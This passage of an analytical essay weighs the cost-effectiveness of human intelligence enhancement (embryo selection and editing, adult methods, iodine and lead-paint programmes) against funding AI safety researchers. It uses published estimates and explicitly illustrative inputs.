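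The cost per person at seven SD depends heavily on the size of the gain. If effects between siblings are 0.82 times as large, the gain falls from 3.3 SD to 2.7 SD, or 41 points. The price per point rises only to about $2,400, but people at seven SD become more than ten times rarer, at about one in 110,000, and each costs over $10 billion. At 0.55 times the original size, the gain would be about 27 points, and almost none of the children would reach seven SD.

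Families and donors might pay less than that, and the donors' share could be small. Benson-Tilsen has also argued that reprogenetics should end up costing about as much as IVF, within reach of the middle class, and that parents who want a healthy and clever child would pay most of it themselves.

### Does the arithmetic hold far from the average?

Multiplying 10 SD by a third assumes that the variants' effects add up, however many a person carries. GeneSmith defends this by arguing that most of the inherited variation in traits like height and intelligence, somewhere between 50% and 80%, looks additive. Breeders have also made chickens about 40 SD heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining existing variants.

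Benson-Tilsen makes a similar argument by counting. Suppose 10,000 variants affect IQ and the average person carries the helpful version of 5,000. People five and six SD above average already carry about 5,250 and 5,300, and someone at seven SD would carry about 5,350. He finds it strange to expect fifty more to suddenly cause serious psychological problems.

The count is reassuring only about the total number of variants. A child who gains 3.3 SD of IQ in this way has an IQ within the normal human range but a polygenic score 10 SD above the mean, far beyond that of any living person. The extra variants are all ones that geneticists have identified, and nobody has tested what happens when a person carries the IQ-raising version of almost all of them.

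A critic of GeneSmith's post suggests that many variants may adjust the same few settings of the brain, such as how fast it prunes connections. If so, each variant might help because the average person's setting is slightly too low, but a child with all of them would overshoot the best value. The critic compares this to height in basketball, where a 2-metre player is much better than a 1.7-metre one, but a 2.6-metre man can barely walk. Chicken breeding doesn't settle the question, because breeders had many generations in which to discard the failures. GeneSmith concedes this and wants the first enhanced children to stay mostly within the natural range.

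Even successful enhancement would be hard to verify. One person discussing these estimates thought IQ tests could be validated only up to about 150 or 170, so researchers couldn't confirm a gain far beyond that range by testing the children.

GeneSmith estimates that 500 edits to one embryo would add about 50 IQ points with existing data. A critic found that the calculation over-corrected for an unreliable IQ test and ignored that genetic effects are weaker between siblings. Correcting both errors lowers the estimate to about 34 points. GeneSmith's side accepted both corrections but replied that better predictors exist and would roughly make up the difference. Those predictors are unpublished, so outsiders can't check that claim.

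Biologists are also far from making 500 edits. GeneSmith estimates that the state of the art is about 10 cumulative edits in stem cells, and that editing an embryo directly allows perhaps five, because the gene editors have only about a day to work before the cells divide. The largest single variants add around half an IQ point each, so ten edits would at best raise IQ as much as choosing among ten embryos.

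The journalist Katherine Long told KQED that Lucas Harrington, the founder of the embryo-editing company Preventive, believes a cycle could one day cost as little as $2,000 to $5,000. He was thinking of sickle cell disease, which a change to a single gene can prevent. Raising IQ would take hundreds of changes, so his price is almost no help in estimating what that would cost.

### Adult methods

The figures for methods that work on adults are even weaker. Benson-Tilsen's table of made-up numbers can't support a calculation, so the reasons he gives for each method matter more. He puts the optimistic ceiling for editing adult brain cells at 2 or 3 SD, because many of the relevant genes are no longer active by adulthood, the periods when a child's brain learns most easily are over, and the gene editors would miss many cells.

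That ceiling is only a little below the 3.3 SD he expects for embryos, and it would apply to people who already work on hard problems. But he doubts adult editing would get near it. In *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, TsviBT (2026) is sceptical that adult editing could have large effects, and asks readers to tell him if they know a good way to speed up research on getting editors into the brain.

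The other adult routes have the same gap. Transplants would need more than 100 million good neurons, and nobody knows how to grow those in a dish. Linking two people's brains might need about a hundredth as many connections as linking areas within one brain. Benson-Tilsen thinks it is worth trying for that reason, but he isn't sure it would make anyone better at philosophy. He says he doesn't know how to speed up brain interfaces beyond what Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, is already doing. He dismisses stimulant drugs, brain training and sleep as too weak to matter.

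If the best-informed supporter of enhancement can't name a grant that would bring an adult method forward, how much a dollar speeds up these routes is unknown and probably small for now. At least one company has drawn the same conclusion. *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (Alexander and Swetlitz, 2025) reports that the founders of Bootstrap Bio, a Californian start-up, moved from adult gene editing to reproductive cells. Scientists and ethicists consider embryo editing unproven and potentially dangerous.

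### What it costs to develop the method

The epigenomic step, resetting the chemical marks on lab-grown cells, is holding up strong reprogenetics. GeneSmith's main hope for solving this is a protein called super-SOX. Sergiy Velychko, then at a Max Planck Institute in Germany, made it by altering one of the proteins that turn skin cells into stem cells. Changing a single amino acid made it bind about a thousand times more strongly to a partner protein, and he then improved it further.

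In mice, super-SOX raised the share of stem-cell embryos that survived to adulthood by 800%, and one cell line gave live births 90% of the time. But Velychko's cells lost some of the marks that tell the embryo which parent a gene came from, and they can't form a placenta, so they need a donor embryo to grow in. Human stem cells made with super-SOX have contributed to the development of mouse embryos, but nobody has used the method to produce a monkey.

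GeneSmith lists several projects that could get past this step or around it, with budgets:

| Project | Budget | What the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chosen chromosomes from several sperm into one egg | $1–3 million | a year of work, mainly to find out whether it is feasible |
| Testing super-SOX in marmosets, a small monkey | $4 million | a first demonstration that the cells can pass on their genes |
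| Making many edits in stem cells (GeneSmith's own company) | $8 million | progress towards dozens or hundreds of edits |
| Growing eggs from stem cells by a faster route | $50 million | roughly one year's acceleration |

These come to about $65 million, the low end of "tens to hundreds of millions". That covers research milestones but not trials in people, years of checking that the first children are healthy, or legal work. In the United States, a clause in the annual spending bill stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to edit embryos, so a company would have to get the law changed or go to one of the dozen or so countries without a ban. The full cost of developing a method that parents could safely buy is therefore probably much higher than the published budgets, but nobody has published a figure.

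The money also funds several routes to the same goal. Chromosome selection would use chromosomes from natural sperm, which already carry the right marks, so it could succeed even if super-SOX failed. GeneSmith therefore recommends funding every route at once.

### How many years a grant buys

Dividing $50 million by one year gives the only published price for acceleration. It comes from GeneSmith's conversations with a founder of Ovelle, one of the companies trying to grow eggs from stem cells, and it covers eggs only. Having eggs a year sooner doesn't bring enhanced children a year sooner if the rest of the method isn't ready. A more careful estimate would be

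*years gained = years the funded step moves forward × chance that this step is holding up the method × chance that nobody else would have paid*

If there is a 30% chance that eggs are the step holding up progress, and a 50% chance that investors would not have provided the money anyway, then $50 million buys an expected 0.15 of a year, at about $330 million per year. Cheap, neglected experiments can look much better. If nobody else would fund a $3 million study of chromosome selection, and it had a 5% chance of removing an obstacle that would otherwise take five more years, it would buy an expected quarter of a year, at $12 million per year. These inputs are all invented, but they suggest that the choice of project could change the cost of a year by a factor of 20 or more.

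Private money makes the last term hard to judge. Conception, another company working on eggs, has raised $38 million. The Donut's *Silicon Valley's new obsession* (2025) reports that Preventive has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. According to Mother Jones (2026), the billionaires who paid for the AI boom now like the idea of enhanced children as a defence against AI. GeneSmith tells investors that almost every technique has a market of its own, in infertility, gene therapy or cattle breeding. If that is true, many of these projects will go ahead without a donor.

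The parts that matter most for strong enhancement may still lack funding. Preventive says it works only on hereditary disease. In the year after Velychko published super-SOX, GeneSmith raised about $100,000 for him, a fortieth of the cost of the marmoset test. Benson-Tilsen attributes this to academic scientists avoiding controversy and speculative roadmaps, and to rules that limit what funders can support in research on human embryos. His Berkeley Genomics Project says it neither can nor plans to speed up most of the mainstream work, and concentrates on the technologies in between.

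In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, ran a small themed round on "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with $2 million to $4 million to give and a deadline of 8 July. Benson-Tilsen is one of several recommenders who assess the applications with the funder, and he cannot make grants alone. In his list of what he would like to recommend, he asks for projects that address a key bottleneck to strong enhancement and says he is not very interested in small gains in brainpower. His most detailed requests are in reprogenetics, including work on the chemical marks on eggs and sperm, ways of sorting and moving chromosomes, and better statistical genetics. He is also open to work on policy, ethics and public debate.

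At GeneSmith's estimate of $50 million per year of acceleration, the whole round would buy two to four weeks. It could instead pay for the marmoset test, or for a first study of chromosome selection with some money left over. The round is 0.1% to 0.2% of the $1.8 billion that safety funders are expected to give in 2026.

### The third worker and the three-thousandth

Benson-Tilsen asks whether to be the 3rd person in enhancement or the 3000th in AI safety, and treats this imbalance as a reason to give to enhancement. The logarithmic model used for safety careers can quantify this argument. If both fields have the same ideal size and could remove the same total risk, the model implies that a worker who joins three others in enhancement does 1,000 times as much good as one who joins 3,000 in safety.

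Equal stakes is a strong assumption, because the stakes of enhancement depend on the chance that the methods work at all and the chance that the children grow up in time. But with an advantage of 1,000, enhancement could be worthwhile even if its stakes were much lower. If a full safety field could remove 20 percentage points of risk, enhancement would need to remove only 0.02 points, or 200 microdooms, for the two workers to do equally well.

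The advantage depends just as much on how steeply returns fall as a field grows, and on who counts as part of the field. In the logarithmic model, doubling a field halves the value of the next worker. Returns could fall more gently, so that a field must quadruple to halve that value, or not fall at all, as in the linear model for safety. If the field includes the mainstream biologists missing from Benson-Tilsen's count, it already has hundreds or thousands of people.

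| People counted in enhancement | Logarithmic returns | Gentler returns | Constant returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 32 | 1 |
| 300 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry is how many times as much good a new worker does in enhancement as in a safety field of 3,000 people, when the stakes are equal. If enhancement had 300 people and returns diminished more slowly, it would need to be able to remove more than 6 percentage points of risk to match a safety field that could remove 20. The three people in Benson-Tilsen's comparison are presumably those who work deliberately on strong enhancement. That count is too low if mainstream biologists are solving the same problems.

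The formula is also least reliable for very small fields. Three people can write roadmaps and organise conferences, but they can't run a marmoset colony. Some research yields almost nothing until a team has a laboratory, equipment and several kinds of expertise, so the tenth worker may add more than the third. Each worker also costs more in biology. The marmoset test alone costs $4 million, as much as the 20-year safety career priced earlier.

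Counting dollars narrows the gap further. Preventive and Conception have together raised $68 million. Even if they had raised it all in one year, safety spending in 2026 would be about 26 times as large. With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, the next dollar would then do about 26 times as much good in enhancement as in safety. But a donor who thinks enhancement has a 3% chance of mattering in time, and otherwise rates the two fields equally, would still prefer safety.

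## What an enhanced researcher would be worth

The comparison between the third worker and the three-thousandth assumed that all workers are equally good. Supporters of enhancement expect a few people to be far better than the rest, so an estimate has to convert a gain in IQ into research output, and then into microdooms. This takes two numbers. The multiplier, m, is an enhanced researcher's useful research output over a career divided by an ordinary researcher's. The safety share, a, is the fraction of enhanced people who work on reducing AI risk.

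Nobody has yet raised a person's IQ by 50 points, so the evidence on m comes from people who were very able to begin with.

### What able teenagers went on to do

In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), the economists Agarwal and Gaule followed the later careers of all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. In this yearly contest, secondary-school students attempt six hard problems for up to 42 points. After adjusting for differences between countries and years, the economists found that each extra point was associated with 2.6% more publications, 4.3% more citations and a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a mathematics doctorate.

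Scores had a standard deviation of 11.3 points, so a person one SD above another would have about 34% more publications and 63% more citations. Someone with a perfect score would have roughly three times the publications and six times the citations of someone who scored zero. Only 22% of participants earned a doctorate in mathematics, so some of this difference arises because high scorers were more likely to stay in the field. An estimate for enhancement should count that part in a, the share who do the work, not in m.

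A high score might also help someone's career regardless of their ability. To test this, Agarwal and Gaule compared people who had just earned a medal with people who had just missed one. The medal had no detectable effect, although the estimates were imprecise. Points on the two hardest problems predicted later publications nearly twice as well as points on the other four, which also suggests that ability matters. But score, country and year together explained only about 14% of the variation in output. At the same score, people from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers, about the same difference as that associated with scoring 12 points lower. An enhanced child who grows up without good universities could lose much of the advantage, and scholarships for able students in poor countries might produce more good researchers without any new biology.

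The gap is much wider for the rarest achievements. A gold medallist with a doctorate was 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as a typical graduate of a top-ten doctoral programme, though that ratio rests on fewer than ten winners. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) used a broader measure, 126 major science prizes awarded between 2010 and 2023. One in 56 mathematics Olympiad gold medallists had won one, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists and one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful university in the comparison. Olympiads in other sciences predicted much less. The biology contest had produced no winners and the chemistry contest one.

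The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in 1971, has followed able children for even longer. It finds them by giving 12-year-olds the SAT, a university entrance test. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of 380 people who had scored in the top one in 10,000. By their mid-thirties, just over half had a doctorate and 14.5% held a patent, compared with about 1% of American adults in each case. The team also surveyed people who had entered leading graduate programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science. Of these, 26.6% held a patent, which suggests that choosing a scientific career matters as well as ability.

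*When lightning strikes twice* (Makel et al., 2016) found similar careers in a separate group of 259 equally able children. By age 40, 37% had doctorates and 9% held patents.

Within the top 1% of ability, which starts at an IQ of about 137, more ability still helps. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, reviewed the evidence and found little consistent support for some psychologists' suspicion that ability stops mattering above a certain level. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* covers 1,586 people in the top 1%. Those with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication, even among people with the same level of degree. According to RIOT IQ's *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial Than Moderately High Intelligence*,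 a page from a company that offers an IQ test, the odds of holding a patent are three times as high in the top quarter of the top 1% as in the bottom quarter.

The link looks much weaker across the whole population. Wai and Brown cite a correlation of 0.16 between ability and creative achievement, or 0.19 for achievement in science, so ability explains less than 4% of the variation in achievement. The true link is probably stronger, because most of the underlying studies asked people to report their own achievements, and they left out groups chosen for high ability. Interests and hours worked also affect achievement.

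### Most of the output comes from a few people

Scientific output is distributed far more unevenly than IQ. In the Olympiad data, the average participant received 34.6 citations and the most cited received 11,062, about 7% of all participants' citations. The distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme cases make up much of the total. The average of a small group therefore depends on whether it includes one of them.

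Average research output looks unremarkable even in the ablest groups. Vanderbilt University (2014) reports that about 320 people at the one-in-10,000 level of ability had produced 392 refereed publications in science and technology by age 38. The average was about 1.2 because many had gone into business, law, medicine or the arts.

If a researcher's output depends on several factors that multiply together, such as ability, persistence, training and luck, then raising everyone's ability would also raise the output of the most productive people, and a few enhanced people might produce enormous amounts. But most enhanced people would still lack one of the other factors, so their output would look ordinary.

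### Beyond the measured range

Strong enhancement, at seven SD, means an IQ of about 205. The most able people in these studies, only a few hundred of them, had IQs of about 160. The tests also have ceilings, so an 800 on the SAT or a perfect Olympiad paper doesn't show whether a person is at five SD or seven. Naturally able people differ from others in their families, schools and friends, and embryo selection or editing would not provide these.

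The average child from Benson-Tilsen's $100,000 method would have an IQ of about 150, which is inside the measured range, but m still depends on how one extends the data. Suppose an ordinary safety researcher has an IQ of 130. One could assume that output triples with every 11 IQ points, which is about the gap between the top and bottom quarters of the top 1% if scores follow the bell curve. Or one could assume that output rises in a straight line with IQ, with the 0.19 correlation and output as uneven as the Olympiad citations.

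| Assumption | m at IQ 150 | m at IQ 205 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, correlation of 0.19 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Tripling with every 11 points | 7 | 1,800 |

The second row cannot hold indefinitely for patents, since the odds refer to the share of people who hold at least one patent, which cannot exceed 100%. The amount or quality of a person's research has no such limit. At seven SD the two readings differ by a factor of 600, and no existing data can show which is closer, so any multiplier for strong enhancement is a guess.

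### The price of an enhanced birth

With m and a, the price follows from the value of an ordinary safety career:

*price per microdoom = cost per birth ÷ (a × m × microdooms averted by an ordinary career)*

In the logarithmic model, an ordinary career in a field of 3,000 averts 5.8 microdooms. With a multiplier of 10 and a safety share of 1%, each birth averts 0.01 × 10 × 5.8 = 0.58 microdooms in expectation. At $100,000 per birth, that is about $170,000 per microdoom, compared with $690,000 for an ordinary career.

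These inputs are illustrative, and the example makes no allowance yet for delay or for the chance of harm. The price changes in proportion to each input:

| Safety share | m = 3 | m = 10 | m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5.7 million | $1.7 million | $170,000 |
| 1% | $570,000 | $170,000 | $17,000 |
| 10% | $57,000 | $17,000 | $1,700 |

An m of 10 has a precedent in safety estimates. In the CAIS models, a talented scientist's year of work on trojans is worth 84 QARYs. The choice of topic accounts for a factor of ten, and the remaining factor of about eight comes mostly from the scientist's ability. An m of 10 is also a little above the steeper estimate for an IQ of 150.

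The safety share has even less evidence behind it. David T asked how many of the world's ablest people work on existential risk, and the answer has a rough upper limit. About 800,000 people alive are at the one-in-10,000 level. Even if all 3,000 safety workers came from that group, the share would be 0.4%, or perhaps twice that after leaving out children and retired people. The 1% in the example is therefore higher than today's share. Among the 380 people whom Lubinski and colleagues surveyed, 46% worked in university teaching, engineering or science, so about one in 46 people in those fields would have to choose AI safety to reach 1%.

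The share of enhanced people who work on AI safety could be higher if the first parents to use the method worry about AI and pass that worry on, or if research on AI risk becomes a standard scientific career by the time the children grow up. Others may prefer to build AI, as three Olympiad participants on OpenAI's founding team did, and any harm they do has to be subtracted from the estimate.

The formula also leaves out the $4 million that each researcher, enhanced or not, needs for salary and computing. At a 1% share, 100 births cost $10 million and yield one safety researcher. Adding the $4 million brings the total to $14 million for 58 microdooms, which raises the price to about $240,000 per microdoom. If parents pay for the births, the donor pays mainly the $4 million, and the price falls to about $69,000, a tenth of the price for an ordinary career because m is 10.

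Each enhanced researcher would also be worth less if there were many of them. Suppose 100,000 births produce 1,000 safety researchers, each worth ten ordinary ones. The field would grow from 3,000 researchers to the equivalent of 13,000. Under the logarithmic model, that would avert about 25,000 microdooms, less than half of the 58,000 that the simple multiplication gives. The cost per microdoom, excluding salaries, would rise from $170,000 to about $390,000.

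### Does alignment research add up?

All of these calculations assume that researchers' contributions can be added together, so that ten ordinary researchers can replace one enhanced researcher with an m of 10. On that assumption, enhancement is just another way to buy labour.

There is a good case for this additive picture. Much of safety work divides into pieces, such as testing a model for deception, finding a flaw in a monitoring system or repeating an earlier experiment, and each piece can lower the risk a little. Studies find that achievement rises steadily with ability, with no level at which people suddenly begin to do a different kind of work. Most great science also comes from people without early signs of genius. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Olympiad participants won 5% of the major science prizes in their sample and about 13% of those in mathematics. The contests were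 small when many of the prizewinners were at school, which weakens the comparison, but the gap between participants and others is large.

Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky and Soares think that solving alignment takes ability above some threshold, and that no number of today's researchers could solve it in the time available. If so, an ordinary career averts almost no risk. Then m, which is an enhanced researcher's output divided by an ordinary one's, has no upper limit, and the cost of averting a microdoom through ordinary research becomes enormous.

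Their best argument concerns judgement. Hiring people who cannot recognise a sound solution adds proposals but no way to choose among them. Some problems are also hard to divide among researchers. Grigori Perelman, an Olympiad gold medallist, proved the Poincaré conjecture after mathematicians had worked on it for about a century, and a hundred average mathematicians would probably not have done it. But his proof also supports the additive picture, because he built on a programme that the mathematician Richard Hamilton had begun, and his ability, though exceptional, was within the natural range.

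A donor who is unsure which picture is right can weight them. Suppose that in the threshold case, ordinary careers avert nothing, and 1,000 enhanced researchers could together remove the 20 percentage points of risk that the logarithmic model allows a full field. Each of them then averts 200 microdooms. In the additive case, the earlier inputs stand. Leaving out pay for enhanced researchers, the prices per microdoom become:

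| Chance that alignment has a threshold | Ordinary career | Enhanced birth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $690,000 | $170,000 |
| 50% | $1.4 million | $78,000 |
| 90% | $6.9 million | $54,000 |

Raising the chance of a threshold from zero to 90% makes enhancement about three times cheaper and ordinary research ten times more expensive. Most of the change in the comparison therefore comes from doubts about ordinary research, and a donor who holds those doubts should lower the estimate for alignment grants before raising the one for enhancement. Anyone who has already lowered the 20 points in the logarithmic model because alignment may be too hard should not apply the discount again. The discount mostly does not apply to governance grants that delay AGI, because a treaty does not depend on solving alignment.

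The threshold could also be too high for most enhanced people. If it is seven SD, each person who reaches it would cost about $1 billion by the $100,000 method. With a safety share of 1%, getting one such person into safety work would take $100 billion of births. To be as cost-effective as an ordinary career at $690,000 in the additive picture, that person would have to remove about 14.5 percentage points of existential risk. Nobody knows how high the threshold is. Enhancement looks much better in the threshold picture only if many enhanced people could reach the threshold, or if better methods bring the average child much closer to seven SD.

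### When AI systems do the research

In both pictures, ideas come from human researchers, but AI systems now do part of that work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still set the priorities.

In the additive picture, AI's effect on m depends on which part of the job it takes over. Suppose an ordinary researcher spends 80% of the time carrying out studies and 20% choosing them and judging the results. An enhanced researcher who is 20 times as fast at the first part and twice as fast at the second has an m of about 7, which falls to 2 if AI does the first part for everyone. If the enhanced researcher is instead twice as fast at carrying out studies and 20 times as fast at choosing and judging, m starts at about 2.4 and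 rises to 20 if AI carries out the studies.

Existing studies mostly measure the part of research that AI is taking over. Agarwal and Gaule note that Olympiad problems have known solutions, which students must find quickly and alone, while research also involves forming concepts and hypotheses. AI systems can now produce mathematics in bulk. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model and warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on unpublished research questions from two AI papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

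Two cases are a small sample, and the systems are improving quickly. If AI also becomes good at judging research, and people have grounds to trust its judgement, it might help ordinary researchers pass the threshold, and enhanced ones would add less. People who think today's researchers cannot recognise a sound alignment solution will doubt that they could recognise one written by AI, and will expect researchers who can to become more valuable.

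## What a small rise in a whole population's ability is worth

Enhancement could also mean a tiny gain for a very large number of people. Some ways to do this already exist, and they are cheap.

### One per cent for every scientist

In *Three Ways to Advance Science* (2008), Bostrom imagined a cheap and completely safe drug that improved cognitive performance by 1%, a change that any one person would barely notice. If all the world's 10 million scientists took it, he argued, science would speed up about as much as it would from adding 100,000 scientists, which is more than an Einstein or a Darwin could contribute. In another version of the essay, 80,000 Hours' *3 Ways to Advance Science* (2012), the gain is at least that large and probably much larger.

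Both versions assume, without argument, that output rises at least in proportion to performance. It is also unclear what 1% means on an IQ scale, which has no natural zero and could just as well have been given an average of 500. If the drug adds one IQ point, the two assumptions used above for an enhanced researcher imply that a researcher's output rises by about 2.5% (the straight line) or about 10% (the steep curve, where output triples every 11 points). The drug would then be worth 250,000 to 1 million new scientists, which favours the bolder version.

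Those rates are probably inflated, though, because they come from comparing scientists with each other. Part of an able scientist's advantage comes from winning jobs, grants and laboratory places that somebody else doesn't get. If everyone improves by a point, the number of laboratory places stays the same, so the true gain could be smaller than Bostrom's 1%.

If he is right and every AI safety researcher takes the drug, the field averts about 173 more microdooms, the same as adding 1% more workers in the logarithmic model. That figure doesn't account for the drug's effect on the people who build AI, who would take it too.

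### What a higher average does at the top

A small rise in average IQ causes a much larger proportional rise in the number of people with very high IQs. On the usual bell curve, 3.2 people in 100,000 have an IQ above 160, which is four SD above the mean. If everyone gained one point, 160 would be only 3.93 SD above the new mean, and 4.2 people in 100,000 would exceed it. This 1% rise in the average would increase the number of people above 160 by about a third, from roughly 250,000 to 335,000 in a population of 8 billion.

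A one-point rise in mean IQ has a larger proportional effect at higher thresholds. It adds about 17% to the number of people more than two SD above the original mean, and about 60% to the number more than seven SD above it. The 60% increase hardly matters, because it raises the expected number of such people alive from 0.01 to 0.016.

All of this requires the gain to reach people across the whole range. Public health measures mostly help children whom a deficiency or a poison has held back, and the same rise in the average can then do much less at the top:

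| Who gains | Rise in the average | People above 160, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 1 point | 1 point | 3.2 → 4.2 |
| A tenth of people, of all abilities, recover 10 lost points | 1 point | 2.9 → 3.2 |
| The lowest-scoring tenth gain 10 points | 1 point | 3.2 → 3.2 |

In the second row, the other nine-tenths of the population already include nearly everyone above 160, so helping the remaining tenth increases the number above 160 by only about 10%. In the third row, nobody who gains comes close to 160.

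Lead and iodine deficiency fall somewhere between these two rows, since a poisoned child might otherwise have been brilliant. The population's starting average also matters. GiveWell calculates that in a population with an average IQ of 80, a gain of four points would cut the share of people below 70 from about 25% to 18%. If scores still follow a bell curve that far out, the same gain would raise the number above 160 from about 5 to 20 per 100 million, compared with an increase of about 6,300 per 100 million in a population that averages 100. The gain in the lower-scoring population is worth a great deal to the people in it, but it adds very few exceptional researchers.

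### What a point costs

The best trial evidence is on iodine, which the thyroid needs to make hormones that a child's brain depends on. GiveWell found six randomised trials that each gave iodine or a placebo to 149 to 310 children aged about 5 to 12, then tested them 4 to 22 months later. Only four trials reported enough to calculate an effect, with results from 0.01 SD in Bangladesh to 0.88 SD in Malawi. GiveWell puts most weight on two more recent trials, in New Zealand and Albania, which average 0.24 SD, or roughly four IQ points. It also worries that the gains may fade, and about publication bias, because each team could choose among many cognitive tests. Founders Pledge's *Iodine Global Network* puts the gain at about three points.

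Adding iodine to salt costs $0.02 to $0.10 per person per year. The whole population eats the salt, but this calculation counts IQ gains only in children. If children under 15 are 40% of the population, the upper price is $0.25 per child per year, or $3.75 over a childhood. If each child gains four points, each point costs a little under $1 at the upper price and about $0.20 at the lower.

A national programme probably achieves less than a trial, since some children already get enough iodine and some of the salt contains too little. Ghana passed an iodisation law in 1996, but a district survey in 2007 still found moderate deficiency. In Ethiopia, *Iodized salt has large impacts on child health and test scores* compares school-leaving exam scores from 2003 to 2019 between children with more and less exposure to iodised salt in the womb and infancy. The national average gain was 0.09 SD for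 those with the longest exposure. If the gain in IQ was also 0.09 SD, that is about 1.4 points, and the cost rises to nearly $3 per point.

Most of the estimates for lead paint come from the Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), the charity that does the work. It tests paint on sale in poorer countries, shows governments the results, and helps manufacturers switch ingredients. LEEP expects 13 of its country programmes to cost about $4 million in total, including government spending, and to spare 46.6 million children from lead paint at home by 2100. That is about 9 cents per child. LEEP also cites an earlier Founders Pledge estimate of $1.66 per child.

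LEEP counts health and income, not IQ points. If preventing lead exposure saves each child one IQ point, the price per point equals the price per child. Kolota's estimate of less than $1 per point therefore requires a gain of only a tenth of a point per child at LEEP's price, but about 1.7 points at the Founders Pledge price.

Several of LEEP's inputs are guesses. In its earlier model for Malawi, LEEP assumed that paint causes 20% of lead exposure and that, without its work, the government would have acted eight years later. If paint causes only 5%, the cost of a year of healthy life, or its equivalent in income, rises from $8 to $34. Rethink Priorities' *Exposure to lead paint in low- and middle-income countries* puts paint's share of the economic burden of lead at about 7.5%, with a range of 2% to 15%.

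There is now some evidence that paint makers respond. According to LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026), the market share of brands that use lead-based ingredients in Malawi fell from 89% in 2021 to 4%, though contamination still puts brands with 48% of the market over the legal limit. An additional dollar may do less good than the average one, because LEEP took in $13.3 million in 2025 and spent $4.9 million, with most of the surplus reserved for planned work. GiveWell's *Pure Earth*, about a grant to another charity that works on lead, reports that GiveWell staff would not have been surprised if the grant did substantially more or substantially less good than a donation to GiveWell's top charities.

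Rich countries pay far more per point because they have already taken the cheap steps. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2024) expects its rule on replacing lead water pipes to save up to 200,000 IQ points a year. The benefits are $13.5 billion to $25.1 billion a year, up to 13 times the costs, which suggests a cost of around $1.9 billion, or just under $10,000 per point. *Eliminating lead service lines yields huge benefits for reducing premature cardiovascular deaths* (Neltner 2023) gives a cost of $2.1 billion to $2.9 billion a year for the proposed version of the rule. Dividing the whole cost by IQ points overstates the cost per point, because the rule should also prevent up to 1,500 early deaths from heart disease each year, which would account for up to $15 billion of the benefits at $10 million per life.

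### How many parents would have to screen their embryos

Embryo screening can also raise a population's average, but only by the gain per child multiplied by the share of births that use it. If screening five embryos gains 3.5 points, about 29% of all births would have to come from screened embryos to raise the average of that year's children by one point. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016 and 2017, gives an upper bound of nine points for the best of ten embryos. Even with that gain, the share would have to be about 11%.

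Every one of those births requires IVF. If 3% of births in a country come from IVF and all of these parents screen, the average of the birth cohort rises by about 0.1 points and the number of children who will exceed 160 rises by about 5%. Because the gain is concentrated in a few families, this is somewhat more than the 3% increase that the same total gain would produce if it were spread over everyone. The average for all adults rises much more slowly, because older generations gain nothing.

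In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) concluded that embryo selection by itself would probably have significant but not drastic effects over 50 years, although the gains could build up over generations. They expected larger effects if selection were combined with eggs and sperm made from stem cells. Attitudes might also shift. In 2004, only 28% of Americans approved of choosing embryos for strength or intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that most Americans opposed IVF until the first IVF baby was born and then came to support it.

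### From IQ points to microdooms

Suppose a donor spends $1 million on a measure that costs $1 per IQ point, and a million children gain one point each. Converting that gain to microdooms takes three steps.

The first step is to estimate how many of the donor's million children would work on AI safety without the extra point. About 3,000 of the world's roughly 5 billion working-age adults do, or 0.6 per million, so the children will include 0.6 safety researchers if they join the field at today's rate. The second step is to estimate how much more safety work the children do because of the extra point, which is 2.5% on the straight line and 10% on the steep curve. If the field recruits only people with IQs above 160, and the gain reaches children of every ability, it will have about a third more people to draw on. The last step is to multiply the product of the first two by the 5.8 microdooms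 that an ordinary career averts.

| Effect of one IQ point on safety work | Extra careers | Microdooms averted | Price per microdoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% more output | 0.015 | 0.09 | $11 million |
| 10% more output | 0.06 | 0.35 | $2.9 million |
| A third more people above 160 | 0.2 | 1.2 | $860,000 |

The best case here comes close to an ordinary safety career, which costs $690,000 per microdoom. That case doesn't fit lead or iodine, because the gain goes mostly to children in poor countries, who are less likely to become safety researchers, whatever their ability. GiveWell reports that the psychologist James Flynn thought the benefits of a higher IQ might depend on the opportunities a country offers. If these children join the field at a tenth of the world rate, every cost in the table is ten times higher.

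American children are probably more likely than children elsewhere to end up working in AI safety. If half of all safety workers are American, the US rate is about 12 times the world average. Even at that rate, replacing lead pipes at $10,000 per IQ point would cost between about $700 million and $10 billion per microdoom.

The safety share will probably rise as the field grows, but in the logarithmic model this doesn't lower the price, because each career averts proportionally less risk. Even if every person on Earth gained a point and the safety workforce grew by a third, the growth would avert only about 5,000 microdooms in this model, or half a percentage point of risk.

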